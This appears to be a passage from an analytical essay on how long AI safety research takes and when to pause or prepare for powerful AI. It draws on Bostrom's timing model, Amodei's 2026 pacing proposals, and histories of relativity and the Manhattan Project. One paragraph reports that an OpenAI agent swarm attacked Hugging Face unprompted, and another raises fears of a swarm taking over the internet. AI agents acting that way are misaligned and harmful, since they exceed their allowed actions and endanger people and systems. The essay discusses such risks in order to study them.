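(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and k the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the risk is about 19 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes 9.4 years.

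Both faster and slower safety research can shorten the wait before launching superintelligence. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a world that starts at 50 percent risk should wait 3.9 years if research halves the risk every year, and 1.7 years if it removes 90 percent a year. If research removes only 1 percent a year, the world should launch at once, because too many people would die while waiting for a small improvement. This resembles the result in the first table, where a very long chain is a poor reason to hurry.

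Bostrom assumes that each year of research reduces risk steadily. In a strict chain, nothing improves until the last step, so the only sensible choices are to launch now or wait for the end. If we put such a chain into his basic model, with risk staying at 50 percent until the chain is complete and then falling to 5 percent, waiting gives people alive today more expected years as long as the chain takes less than about 27 years. Soares's 25-year programme falls just within that limit. If the risk starts at 20 percent, a chain longer than about seven years is not worth the wait. A person who is only moderately worried about AI therefore cannot use a 25-year chain to justify a 25-year delay on these grounds.

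Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary. He expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system, perhaps with its help. In his example, research removes risk at 70 percent a year for about four months, then at 25 percent a year for another year. This cuts the risk by almost half in 1.3 years. The same cut would take nearly thirteen years at 5 percent a year, one of the rates he uses for research before AGI. He therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20 percent. If people could choose the timing freely, they would do best to have AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise could have.

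Those rates are assumptions, and people who hold the strong serial view reject the important one. If researchers need a theory before they can learn much from the dangerous system, as Byrnes warns they might, they may gain little when it arrives. Giving up five years of work on theory to get the system sooner would then not be worth it.

Bostrom says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because he leaves out future generations. Someone who gives those generations full weight can accept much longer waits. Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder in which waiting is worthwhile until the yearly proportional improvement in safety falls to the yearly risk from other dangers. If other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, and a launch now has an 80 percent chance of being safe, waiting a year is better if it raises that chance above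 80.08 percent. By that standard, even very slow research could justify decades of delay.

### What a delay is worth

Delaying AI by two years has the same effect on a chain as starting the chain two years earlier. In the first case the work finishes in time if T + 2 is at least D, and in the second if T is at least D − 2, which is the same condition. So the first formula also gives the value of delay. Under the chances assumed earlier, a chain that starts now finishes in time with these probabilities:

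| Minimum duration, D | No delay | One year's delay | Two years' delay | Ten years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 years | 53% | 59% | 65% | 100% |
| 17 years | 21% | 23% | 25% | 53% |

For a two- or seven-year chain, a two-year delay adds 10 to 12 points. For a seventeen-year chain it adds only 4, and even odds would require a far longer delay. The table's figures also depend on safety work continuing at full speed. If safety researchers rested during the delay, or if the rules that slowed AI also kept them from the models they needed, D would grow along with T and the benefit would shrink.

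Delaying AI development would help every line of safety research at once, including those already under way, whereas starting early helps only the work that somebody starts. But a delay needs the agreement of companies or governments, while a single funder can start a chain of research this month without asking anybody. A delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many from causes he thinks superintelligence could remove.

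When research has no hard minimum time, a delay can instead be measured by how many extra researchers it replaces. Extending a field's remaining time from five years to seven lets it do 40 percent more work. To do as much in the original five years, it would need 57 percent more researchers if λ is ¾, but about three times as many if λ is 0.3. If λ is close to zero, no realistic amount of hiring would be enough. The harder the work is to divide, the less of a delay's benefit money can buy.

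### An extra year or two

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for such a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He said that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

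He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He did not want to stop training models.

Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say how to use the time. Models were then too weak to deceive or manipulate people in any significant way, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In his view, present models offer an almost endless supply of insight. This is Bostrom's windfall argument applied a little earlier, with time becoming more valuable as the systems available for study get closer to the dangerous ones. Someone who thinks safety depends on a long chain of theoretical work would answer that researchers could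 have worked on it in 2023 without any model, so a pause then would have helped that work as much as one of the same length today.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei would use the extra time for alignment, interpretability, testing, and better operations, such as monitoring and isolating models under test. Researchers can do much of this on present models in fairly short steps, so his case for a delay of a year or two depends on deadlines being near and doesn't require the strong serial view. Suppose AI is equally likely to become critically dangerous at any time in the next four years, and the necessary work takes three. The probability that the work finishes in time is 25 percent without a delay, 50 percent with a one-year delay, and 75 percent with a two-year delay. If the work takes seventeen years, the probability is zero in all three cases.

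Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build and govern it. On 30 November 2026 he described the steps Anthropic would take on its own. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company moved the start of training for its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and transferred more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Reuters also pointed out this difference.

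These figures are small beside the year or two Amodei had asked for. If Anthropic's six weeks delayed the whole industry by six weeks, a seven-year chain would gain about 0.7 points under the chances assumed above. The actual gain is smaller, because other companies did not stop. The total delay from the waiting periods depends on how many models come before the dangerous one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly short and assumes for the sake of argument that there will be six more generations once AI is building its own successors. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between one year and a year and a half, which is close to what Amodei wanted. A year and a half would add about 9 points for a seven-year chain and 3 for a seventeen-year one. These gains are upper limits,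 since a company can keep improving its next model during the wait with older models and human researchers.

Outsiders also have trouble checking such promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic knew its original training date or will know the new one, although the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The exemption makes sense if the rule is meant to give safety work time to catch up, but it would also be the easiest way around the rule. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem if companies gave them enough access.

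A more basic criticism is that a year or two would be too short even if everybody complied. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think people are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts Amodei's premise that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Both disagree with Amodei mainly about D. If the remaining work consists of better monitoring and more tests on existing models, a year or two may be most of the time it needs, but if it includes a missing theory, the bottom row of the table applies.

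A longer delay requires more countries to take part. Lifland notes that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, so a purely American slowdown could not last long enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Political support for even his milder plan is uncertain. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed his first essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to hold China back, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

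Bostrom warns that trying to delay AI can leave people worse off than not trying. If governments stop AI training while chips and algorithms keep improving, progress may be explosive when training resumes. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. He thinks the least risky pause is one in which a leading developer uses up its lead just before deployment, though he estimates current leads at a few months. A few months would be enough for the last tests on a finished system, but would hardly help with a seven-year chain of research that nobody had started.

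## Whether a serial view favours preparing for early or late arrival

Someone who has decided to start safety research now still has to choose which arrival date of powerful AI she should prepare for. She could improve the monitoring of today's AI models, which will help most if powerful AI arrives within a few years, or start developing a theory that will be ready in time only if powerful AI arrives much later. Her choice depends on how likely each date is, whether she can finish in time, and how much work others will have done by then.

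Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, modelled this choice in two ways and got opposite answers. He called arrival within 20 years "soon" and arrival 20 to 70 years away "later". His "soon" therefore runs until 2035 and includes dates that many people would now call medium-term.

### Two models with opposite answers

Both models assume that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt thought that the chance of solving such a problem rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done on it. Going from 10 to 20 person-years then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and the value of one more person-year is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total done before the deadline.

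In what may be called the direct-value model, work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. The value of a little extra work for early arrival, divided by its value for late arrival, is

p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here S stands for soon and L for later, p is the probability of arrival in each period, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work done by the deadline. The last ratio has L on top because an extra person-year is worth less when the total is larger. If people do 100 person-years of work before an early arrival and 1,000 before a late one, an extra person-year adds 1 percent to the early total and 0.1 percent to the late one.

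Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive early as late, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late, and that the problem would receive ten times as much work if AI arrived late. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates extra work was about three times as valuable if aimed at early arrival.

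In the growth model, work done today attracts more work later, so raising the total so far by 1 percent keeps it 1 percent higher permanently. With logarithmic returns, that 1 percent is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. Future totals therefore don't affect the comparison, but the amount of work already done does, because one person-year is a larger share of a smaller total. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work for late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early arrival.

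The two models differ mainly in how they treat the help other people could give in the decades before a late arrival. In the direct-value model, that help makes an extra person-year less important, which favours preparing for early arrival by a factor of ten. In the growth model, an extra person-year today multiplies the help, so the longer wait is no disadvantage. Cotton-Barratt meant the models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The assumption that work will keep growing exponentially until the deadline favours preparing for late arrival, but he thought it unrealistic.

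The estimates behind these results varied a great deal.

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work already done, late to early | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The direct-value model gives 0.12 with all the lowest figures and 153 with all the highest. The growth model ranges from 0.17 to 17. Probably nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the answer. He concluded only weakly that people should give early arrival more attention. He was more confident that neither choice was better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity to prepare for one period would often be better than an ordinary one to prepare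 for the other.

### When the research does not fit

Neither model accounts for research that needs a minimum number of years. A simple correction is to multiply the result by f(S)/f(L), where f is the chance that the research can be finished before the deadline if AI arrives in that period. With the median estimates, the direct-value model then favours late arrival once f(S)/f(L) falls below 1/3.3, or about 0.30. The growth model already favours late arrival, and the factor can only strengthen the case for it.

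Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive at any time within each period. A five-year chain of research then has a 75 percent chance of finishing before an early arrival and is certain to finish before a late one, so the direct-value result falls from 3.3 to about 2.5. A fifteen-year chain has only a 25 percent chance of finishing before an early arrival, and the result is 0.8. The preference switches from early to late arrival when the chain is about fourteen years long. Soares's 25-year chain cannot finish before an early arrival, so the only reason to work on it is that AI may come late.

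That does not make it safe to leave the long chain until later, as the chances of finishing show.

| Chance of finishing | 5-year chain | 25-year chain |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes within 20 years, start now | 75% | 0% |
| AI comes within 20 years, start in ten years | 25% | 0% |
| AI comes in 20 to 70 years, start now | 100% | 90% |
| AI comes in 20 to 70 years, start in ten years | 100% | 70% |

Waiting harms the five-year chain only if AI comes early, and the 25-year chain only if AI comes late. With early arrival 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, a ten-year wait lowers the overall chance of finishing by 9 percentage points for the short chain and 16 for the long one. A person who holds the strong serial view could therefore have more reason to start today than someone who expects a short chain, even though she is preparing for AI decades away. This conclusion depends on the long deadlines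 people expected in 2015. With the nearer dates assumed in the section on starting now, a very long chain gives much less reason to hurry.

A long chain also weakens Cotton-Barratt's main argument for preparing for early arrival, which is that only people working today can do so, while many others will have time to prepare for late arrival. If AI comes in 30 years, a 25-year chain can finish in time only if somebody begins it in the next five years. People who join later can help with its later steps, but they can't make up for a late start. If this reduces the ratio of useful work from ten to three, the direct-value model gives 0.99, even before allowing for the chance that the chain fits in the time available.

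People preparing for early arrival, however, need not attempt the same research. Cotton-Barratt suggested that they might make assumptions about what kind of AI will arrive and look for solutions to some cases instead of a general one. Suppose such a stopgap takes five years and the general theory takes 25. The stopgap then has a 75 percent chance of being finished before an early arrival, and the theory has a 90 percent chance of being finished before a late one. This brings the direct-value result to 2.75 if both protect people equally well, so the stopgap is the better choice if it gives at least 36 percent as much protection as the theory. On the strong serial view it would give much less, so the disagreement is about how well a stopgap would work.

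These calculations are rough, partly because the model with logarithmic returns assigns some value to unfinished work and the strict chain model doesn't. The value of zero for the long chain would also be too low if, as Nesov hopes, automated researchers could finish what people had begun.

### Three dates and two kinds of contributor

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) covers dates closer to those people now debate. It compares how much good people could do if AI fully automated its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

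The benefit of work to prevent an AI takeover is how much it reduces the risk, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding other failures, including a group of fewer than twenty people gaining control of nearly all the world's resources, and a catastrophe such as a war or an engineered pandemic.

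| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia's figures are three to five times Will's, but both value the future most highly if arrival is in 2035. They worried that a very early arrival would make an extreme concentration of power more likely, and that a very late one would give authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence. By their figures, the future is worth 29 or 54 percent more with arrival in 2035 than in 2027, which Forethought rounds to 30 to 50 percent. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point before a 2035 arrival would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points before a 2027 arrival.

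Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well manage this, and advises them to concentrate on early arrival. There are few such people, and the leading AI companies already know many of them. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo similarly noted in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* (2020) that if AI comes soon, people have a good idea which projects will build it, and some of those worried about safety already work there.

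Forethought advises funders, by contrast, to concentrate on dates nearer 2035. It doubts that they could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, because new organisations need time to grow and new researchers need training. With more time, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that could do research under human control. Forethought advises people who want to improve the future in other ways to look further ahead, towards 2045, because it expects humanity to be more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes later.

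Serial dependence affects the advice to researchers and funders differently. At the end of 2026, the three arrival dates were about one, nine and nineteen years away, so a seven-year chain of work could finish before the second and third, but a seventeen-year chain only before the third. A researcher can follow the advice to aim at 2027 only if she can do something useful within about a year. A specialist in monitoring AI models probably can, but a theorist at the beginning of a long chain would have to change subject.

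A funder who thinks a long chain of research steps is necessary can agree to aim at 2035, but she cannot save all her money to hire AI researchers then, because running more copies of them would not by itself shorten the chain. Forethought likewise warns that putting off all preparation for later dates has drawbacks.

Forethought calls its estimates rough and says that another model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 highest. One estimate is also slightly inconsistent, because the factors listed under Mia's name for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. With 0.16, the future is worth about 75 percent more on the 2035 date than on the 2045 date, instead of 93 percent more. The ranking would not change, and the advice to researchers and funders depends much less on it than on what each can achieve in the time available.

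### Planning for many dates

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of picking one. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80 percent interval runs from three years to a hundred. By "transformative" he roughly means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. He compares the situation to a town beside a volcano that may erupt next year or in ten years or more. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says the town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

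Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book needs about five years to have much effect, so on his figures a book project keeps 80 percent of the value it would have if AI could not come first. He used to think there was no time to write another book. He guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI. In the interview, he says that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value and still easily be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives.

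The same reasoning applies to a chain of research. On Ord's dates, a twelve-year chain has about an even chance of finishing. He gives no figure for 25 years, but a smooth curve through his median and the end of his interval implies that a 25-year chain has roughly a one in three chance. A finished 25-year theory would have to be about three times as valuable as the best quick project to be worth choosing. Kokotajlo, whose median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, gives about a 10 percent chance that such AI takes more than 25 years, so for him the theory would have to be about ten times as valuable. The two could be equally sure that safety needs a long chain and still disagree about whether to work on it.

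Ord's dates also change the results of Cotton-Barratt's models. If the two periods start from 2026, Ord gives more than a 50 percent chance to arrival within 20 years and 10 percent to arrival after a century, which leaves less than 40 percent for the 50 years after the first 20. Early arrival is then at least 1.25 times as likely as late arrival, compared with 0.22 times in the 2015 estimates. If the late problem had still received three times as much work as the early one, even the growth model would favour early arrival, by 3.75 to 1. But Ord now sees many more pleas for work aimed at very early dates than at late ones. If the early problem has instead received three times as much work, a probability ratio of 1.25 gives 0.42 to 1, and the growth model favours late arrival again.

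In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that people were neglecting early arrival partly because they feared looking silly if they spent twenty years preparing for AI that did not come. By 2026 Ord was worried about the opposite embarrassment, of spending years on a long project that AI then makes obsolete. He pointed out that a person can feel foolish afterwards and still have made the right decision.

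Ord thinks individuals should specialise rather than each prepare a little for every date, and that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible period. He believes that governments still do too little about early arrival, while AI safety specialists may be relying on it too much. In the discussion of *Broad timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader disputed the point about specialists, arguing that the sooner AI comes, the less likely anybody is to solve alignment first, so people who take early arrival seriously should put more effort into delaying it. MIRI turned to campaigning for delay for much the same reason.

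### Work for early arrival that helps later

Another reader in the same discussion thought most people should prepare for early arrival even if they accept Ord's wide range. The reader put the chance that AI research would be fully automated at 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. They expected work for early dates to remain useful if AI came later, but in their experience work for late dates was less useful if AI came early. Forethought agrees that people who work on early arrival build a research community that can turn to other problems if there is more time.

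Cotton-Barratt's models leave this out because they treat the two problems as independent, an assumption he called unrealistic. Including it could easily change the answer. In the growth model, work for late arrival is worth 1 and work for early arrival 0.66. If work for late arrival is useless when AI comes early, then work for early arrival is the better choice as long as it is more than 34 percent as useful in the late case as work meant for that case.

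How much early work stays useful if AI arrives late depends on the kind of work. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* compares research with training. A master's degree remains quite useful if AI comes later than expected, while anyone who does research for a late arrival has to guess what AI development will look like by then. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years before his essay. A tool for monitoring today's models might be useless on their successors, although the people who built it would still know how to build another. A correct theory of goals that applied to any kind of AI would be less likely to go out of date.

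A field can have trained researchers without having started a long chain of research. If it spends ten years on short projects and then begins a 25-year theory, its chance of finishing before a late arrival is 70 percent, compared with 90 percent if it begins the theory immediately (see the table above). Its chance does not fall if the experience of those ten years shortens the work on the theory by ten years. This could happen if experiments on real systems showed which definitions of a goal were useless. If the experience teaches researchers nothing about the theory, some of them have to work on it from the start of the ten years. A few people may be enough, so a large field could still spend nearly all its effort on preparing for early arrival.

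## What the history of science and large projects shows

The chains of 5, 15 or 25 years in these calculations are assumptions. People who argue about the real lengths usually appeal to history. Soares cites Einstein and Grothendieck, and his critics cite wartime technology. The COVID-19 vaccines of 2020 are a more recent example of a large, fast effort.

Dates alone can't settle the argument, because they give elapsed time, the years people actually took, whereas D is the required time, the fewest years in which they could have done it. Elapsed time also includes mistakes, shortages of money and years when people were busy with something else. If somebody succeeds after eight years, eight years was enough from that starting point, but five might have been enough too. A fast success is therefore good evidence against a long minimum for similar work, while a slow success is only weak evidence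 for one. Elapsed time also depends heavily on the starting date chosen, because all of these projects used results that other people had reached years or decades earlier.

### General relativity, 1907–1915

General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time. In 1907 he had its leading idea, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, and in November 1915 he presented the final equations. *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (Straumann, 2011) reconstructs the steps in between.

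| Period | What Einstein was doing | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 to 1911 | Working mainly on quantum problems, and publishing nothing on gravity after 1907 | 3½ years |
| 1911 to August 1912 | Studying gravity that does not change over time, and concluding that gravity is a matter of geometry | 1 year |
| August to late 1912 | Learning the mathematics and coming very close to the final equations | Under 6 months |
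| Late 1912 to November 1915 | Giving up those equations, defending others, and finally going back | Almost 3 years |

The middle steps depended on one another. Einstein could not look for equations governing the geometry of space and time until he had decided that gravity was geometry, and he could not write them down without a kind of calculus he had never learned. He asked for help from Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days who was now a professor of mathematics in Zürich. Grossmann searched the literature and found that Riemann, Ricci and Levi-Civita had solved the mathematical problem by about 1900, so this step took months instead of decades.

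Einstein and Grossmann published a joint theory in 1913. Grossmann wrote the mathematical part and Einstein the physical part (*Genesis of general relativity*, 2012). Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, writes that the theory had everything in general relativity except the correct field equations, which describe how matter determines the geometry of spacetime.

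Einstein had almost found those as well. Late in 1912 he wrote down the equations that the final theory gives for weak gravity, but he gave them up because they made space slightly curved, and he believed that weak, unchanging gravity must leave it flat. The equations were sound, since the curvature does not spoil the agreement with Newton for slow-moving bodies. Einstein himself had warned in an earlier paper that space might not be flat. He was also misled by arguments about energy and causality. Straumann concludes that he lost almost three years through an error of judgement. This account is partly guesswork, because, as *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) points out, Einstein's notebook gives equations without explaining them.

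Subtracting those three years and the years Einstein spent mainly on quantum problems leaves less than two of the eight years. That probably underestimates the time required, because he remembered thinking about gravity constantly between 1909 and 1912, and parts of the 1913 theory survived into the final one.

Extra people could have shortened the last three years more easily than the first five. Einstein might have avoided most of the delay if somebody had questioned the flat-space assumption in 1913, or if a mathematician had told him about the contracted Bianchi identity, a general fact about curved spaces that shows why his simplest equations failed. It is hard to see how a large team could have divided the work before 1912. A few physicists did pursue other routes at the same time. For example, Gunnar Nordström developed a rival theory, which Einstein and Adriaan Fokker reworked in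 the winter of 1913–14, but it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury.

The mathematician David Hilbert joined very late. Einstein lectured on the unfinished theory in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and on 20 November Hilbert presented a paper that became known for containing essentially the same equations that Einstein presented five days later. However, Sauer (1998), in *The Relativity of Discovery*, describes printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, stamped 6 December, that do not yet contain the explicit equations. He concludes that Einstein could not have got the last step from Hilbert's paper. *Einstein, Hilbert and Equations of Gravitation* objects that somebody cut away part of the proofs, and the equations may have been on the missing piece.

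If Hilbert did find the equations by himself, general relativity could have been completed a few weeks later even if Einstein had died in October 1915. But Hilbert had heard Einstein explain most of the theory, so his success doesn't show that anybody could have replaced Einstein in 1907. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli, quoted by Straumann, later said that Einstein had worked out the theory "alone without simultaneous contributions by other researchers". That description fits the early years much better than the later ones.

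### Grothendieck's algebraic geometry

Soares describes Alexander Grothendieck's work on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, as another case of somebody withdrawing to rethink a subject. But Grothendieck did much of this work with other people. In 1955 Jean-Pierre Serre had introduced sheaves to the field, a tool for combining local information about a shape into information about the whole. Grothendieck built on this and in 1958 presented a programme for rebuilding the subject on schemes, a much more general kind of geometric object. He spent the next twelve years carrying out a large part of the programme at a new research institute near Paris.

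One of Grothendieck's aims was to prove the Weil conjectures, which André Weil published in 1949 and which concern how many solutions an equation has in finite number systems. He needed schemes before he could develop étale cohomology, a way of measuring the shape of a scheme, and he needed étale cohomology to prove the conjectures. He developed étale cohomology with Michael Artin and others in the early 1960s. His student Pierre Deligne proved the last and hardest of the conjectures in 1973, fifteen years after Grothendieck announced the programme.

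Many people worked in parallel within this chain. Jean Dieudonné wrote the foundations with Grothendieck, and members of a seminar that ran through the 1960s took separate topics, lectured on them and wrote them up, filling thousands of pages. Grothendieck and Dieudonné still published only four of the thirteen chapters planned for their main treatise. More writers would have helped them publish more, but the work could not have been divided before somebody thought of building everything on schemes. This fits the claim of Soares's defenders that a field can use many people once it has a framework. Grothendieck took about three years to develop this one.

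The whole chain wasn't necessary either. Bernard Dwork proved one of the Weil conjectures in 1960 without using schemes. Grothendieck had planned to prove the last one by first proving further conjectures, which are still unproved, but Deligne proved it without them, using an idea from another part of mathematics. A planner who drew the critical path in the late 1960s would have included a step that nobody has completed and that turned out not to be needed.

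### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium hit by neutrons produces barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nuclei were splitting. The United States tested the first nuclear bomb on 16 July 1945, just over six and a half years after the discovery.

The work was small for about half of that time. In 1939 several groups found that each split nucleus releases more neutrons, so a chain reaction might be possible. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need surprisingly little uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. The American army took charge in 1942, and the project employed about 125,000 people at its height and cost about $2 billion. By then the main problem was producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium.

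Nobody knew which production method would work, so the Manhattan Project's leaders paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee they built three kinds of plant for separating uranium-235, and at Hanford in Washington they built reactors to make plutonium. They first treated the three separation methods as alternatives but later combined them, feeding slightly enriched uranium from one plant into another for further enrichment. If they had tried one method at a time, a wrong first choice could have delayed the project by years.

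Some steps still had to wait for others. Scientists at Los Alamos planned to set off the plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they received the first samples made in a reactor and discovered that this plutonium would start reacting too early, which they could not have measured until a reactor had made some. The laboratory then moved many of its staff to a design in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. A small group had been studying this design since 1943, and the laboratory tested a finished bomb about a year after the change of plan. Extra people shortened the critical path here because everyone knew what the device had to do and could measure whether it was doing it.

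The earlier history includes a long and avoidable delay. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made new heavy elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anybody followed this up. Hahn and Strassmann's discovery came more than four years later, and a little more chemistry in 1934 might have prevented most of that delay.

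The project is therefore strong evidence for the wartime objection once researchers have a workable idea, but it provides no evidence of what the same money could have bought in 1934, before anybody knew there was something to build.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Scientists in China released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna gave the first volunteer an experimental dose in March, Pfizer and BioNTech announced in November that their vaccine worked, and Britain authorised it on 2 December. Developing a vaccine had usually taken about ten years.

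Vaccine trials normally go through three phases, beginning with a few volunteers and ending with many thousands, and months or years can pass between phases while a company analyses results and raises money. In 2020 the companies developing Covid-19 vaccines overlapped the phases, regulators examined data as they arrived, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked. This saved time mainly by removing the waits between experiments. Governments made it possible by accepting the risk of paying for later steps that an earlier failure would have made worthless.

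Within a vaccine trial, extra volunteers can shorten some waits but not others. Researchers can't tell whether the vaccine works until enough participants have caught the disease. Pfizer's final analysis used 170 cases. Doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves that wait, and Pfizer enrolled about 44,000. But its two doses had to be three weeks apart, and the American regulator asked for a median of at least two months' observation after the second dose. Together these take nearly twelve weeks, however many people volunteer.

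Developers could finish in eleven months only because researchers had already done much of the work. By 1990 researchers had shown that when mice are injected with messenger RNA, their cells make the protein it encodes. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to stop messenger RNA from provoking a harmful immune reaction. By 2017 other researchers had learned to hold a coronavirus protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. These steps took 27 years. Better funding would probably have shortened that, though nobody knows by how much. Karikó had great difficulty getting grants in the 1990s, and interest in coronavirus vaccines faded after the SARS outbreak of 2003.

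### Planck's claim about death

If new ideas win only when their opponents die, as Planck thought, then a chain of conceptual work includes waits that hiring more researchers cannot shorten. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. Soares gives quantum physics as one example of a new generation replacing its teachers' concepts, but the history only partly supports him. Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and a full theory came only in 1925 and 1926. Of the physicists who developed it, Heisenberg and Dirac were in their early twenties, but Schrödinger was 38 and Born 42. Most physicists adopted the theory within a few years, long before the death of Einstein, its most famous critic.

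Azoulay and colleagues studied ordinary progress in medicine and biology rather than revolutions. From 12,935 leading life scientists in the United States, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. They took the papers each had led in the last five years of life and used a topic-matching program to find related papers by anyone, which gave them 3,076 small subfields. They then measured how the number of new papers in these subfields changed after each death, compared with 31,142 subfields built the same way around similar papers by leading scientists who had not died.

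Relative to the comparison group, papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The rise was much larger for important work, with papers that ended up among the most cited 1 percent increasing by 38 percent. Total output rose by about 5 percent, which could be chance. The changes grew over time, and after five years the increase from everyone else had made up for the whole decline among the co-authors.

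This supports Planck only in part. The people who came in were mostly from other subfields, and not necessarily young. The dead scientists usually hadn't kept them out by controlling grants or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award federal research grants and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. The newcomers brought in more recent ideas from elsewhere, but they did not overturn the subfield's existing ideas. The deaths mainly changed what people worked on, since the newcomers wrote less on other subjects and published no more in total than before.

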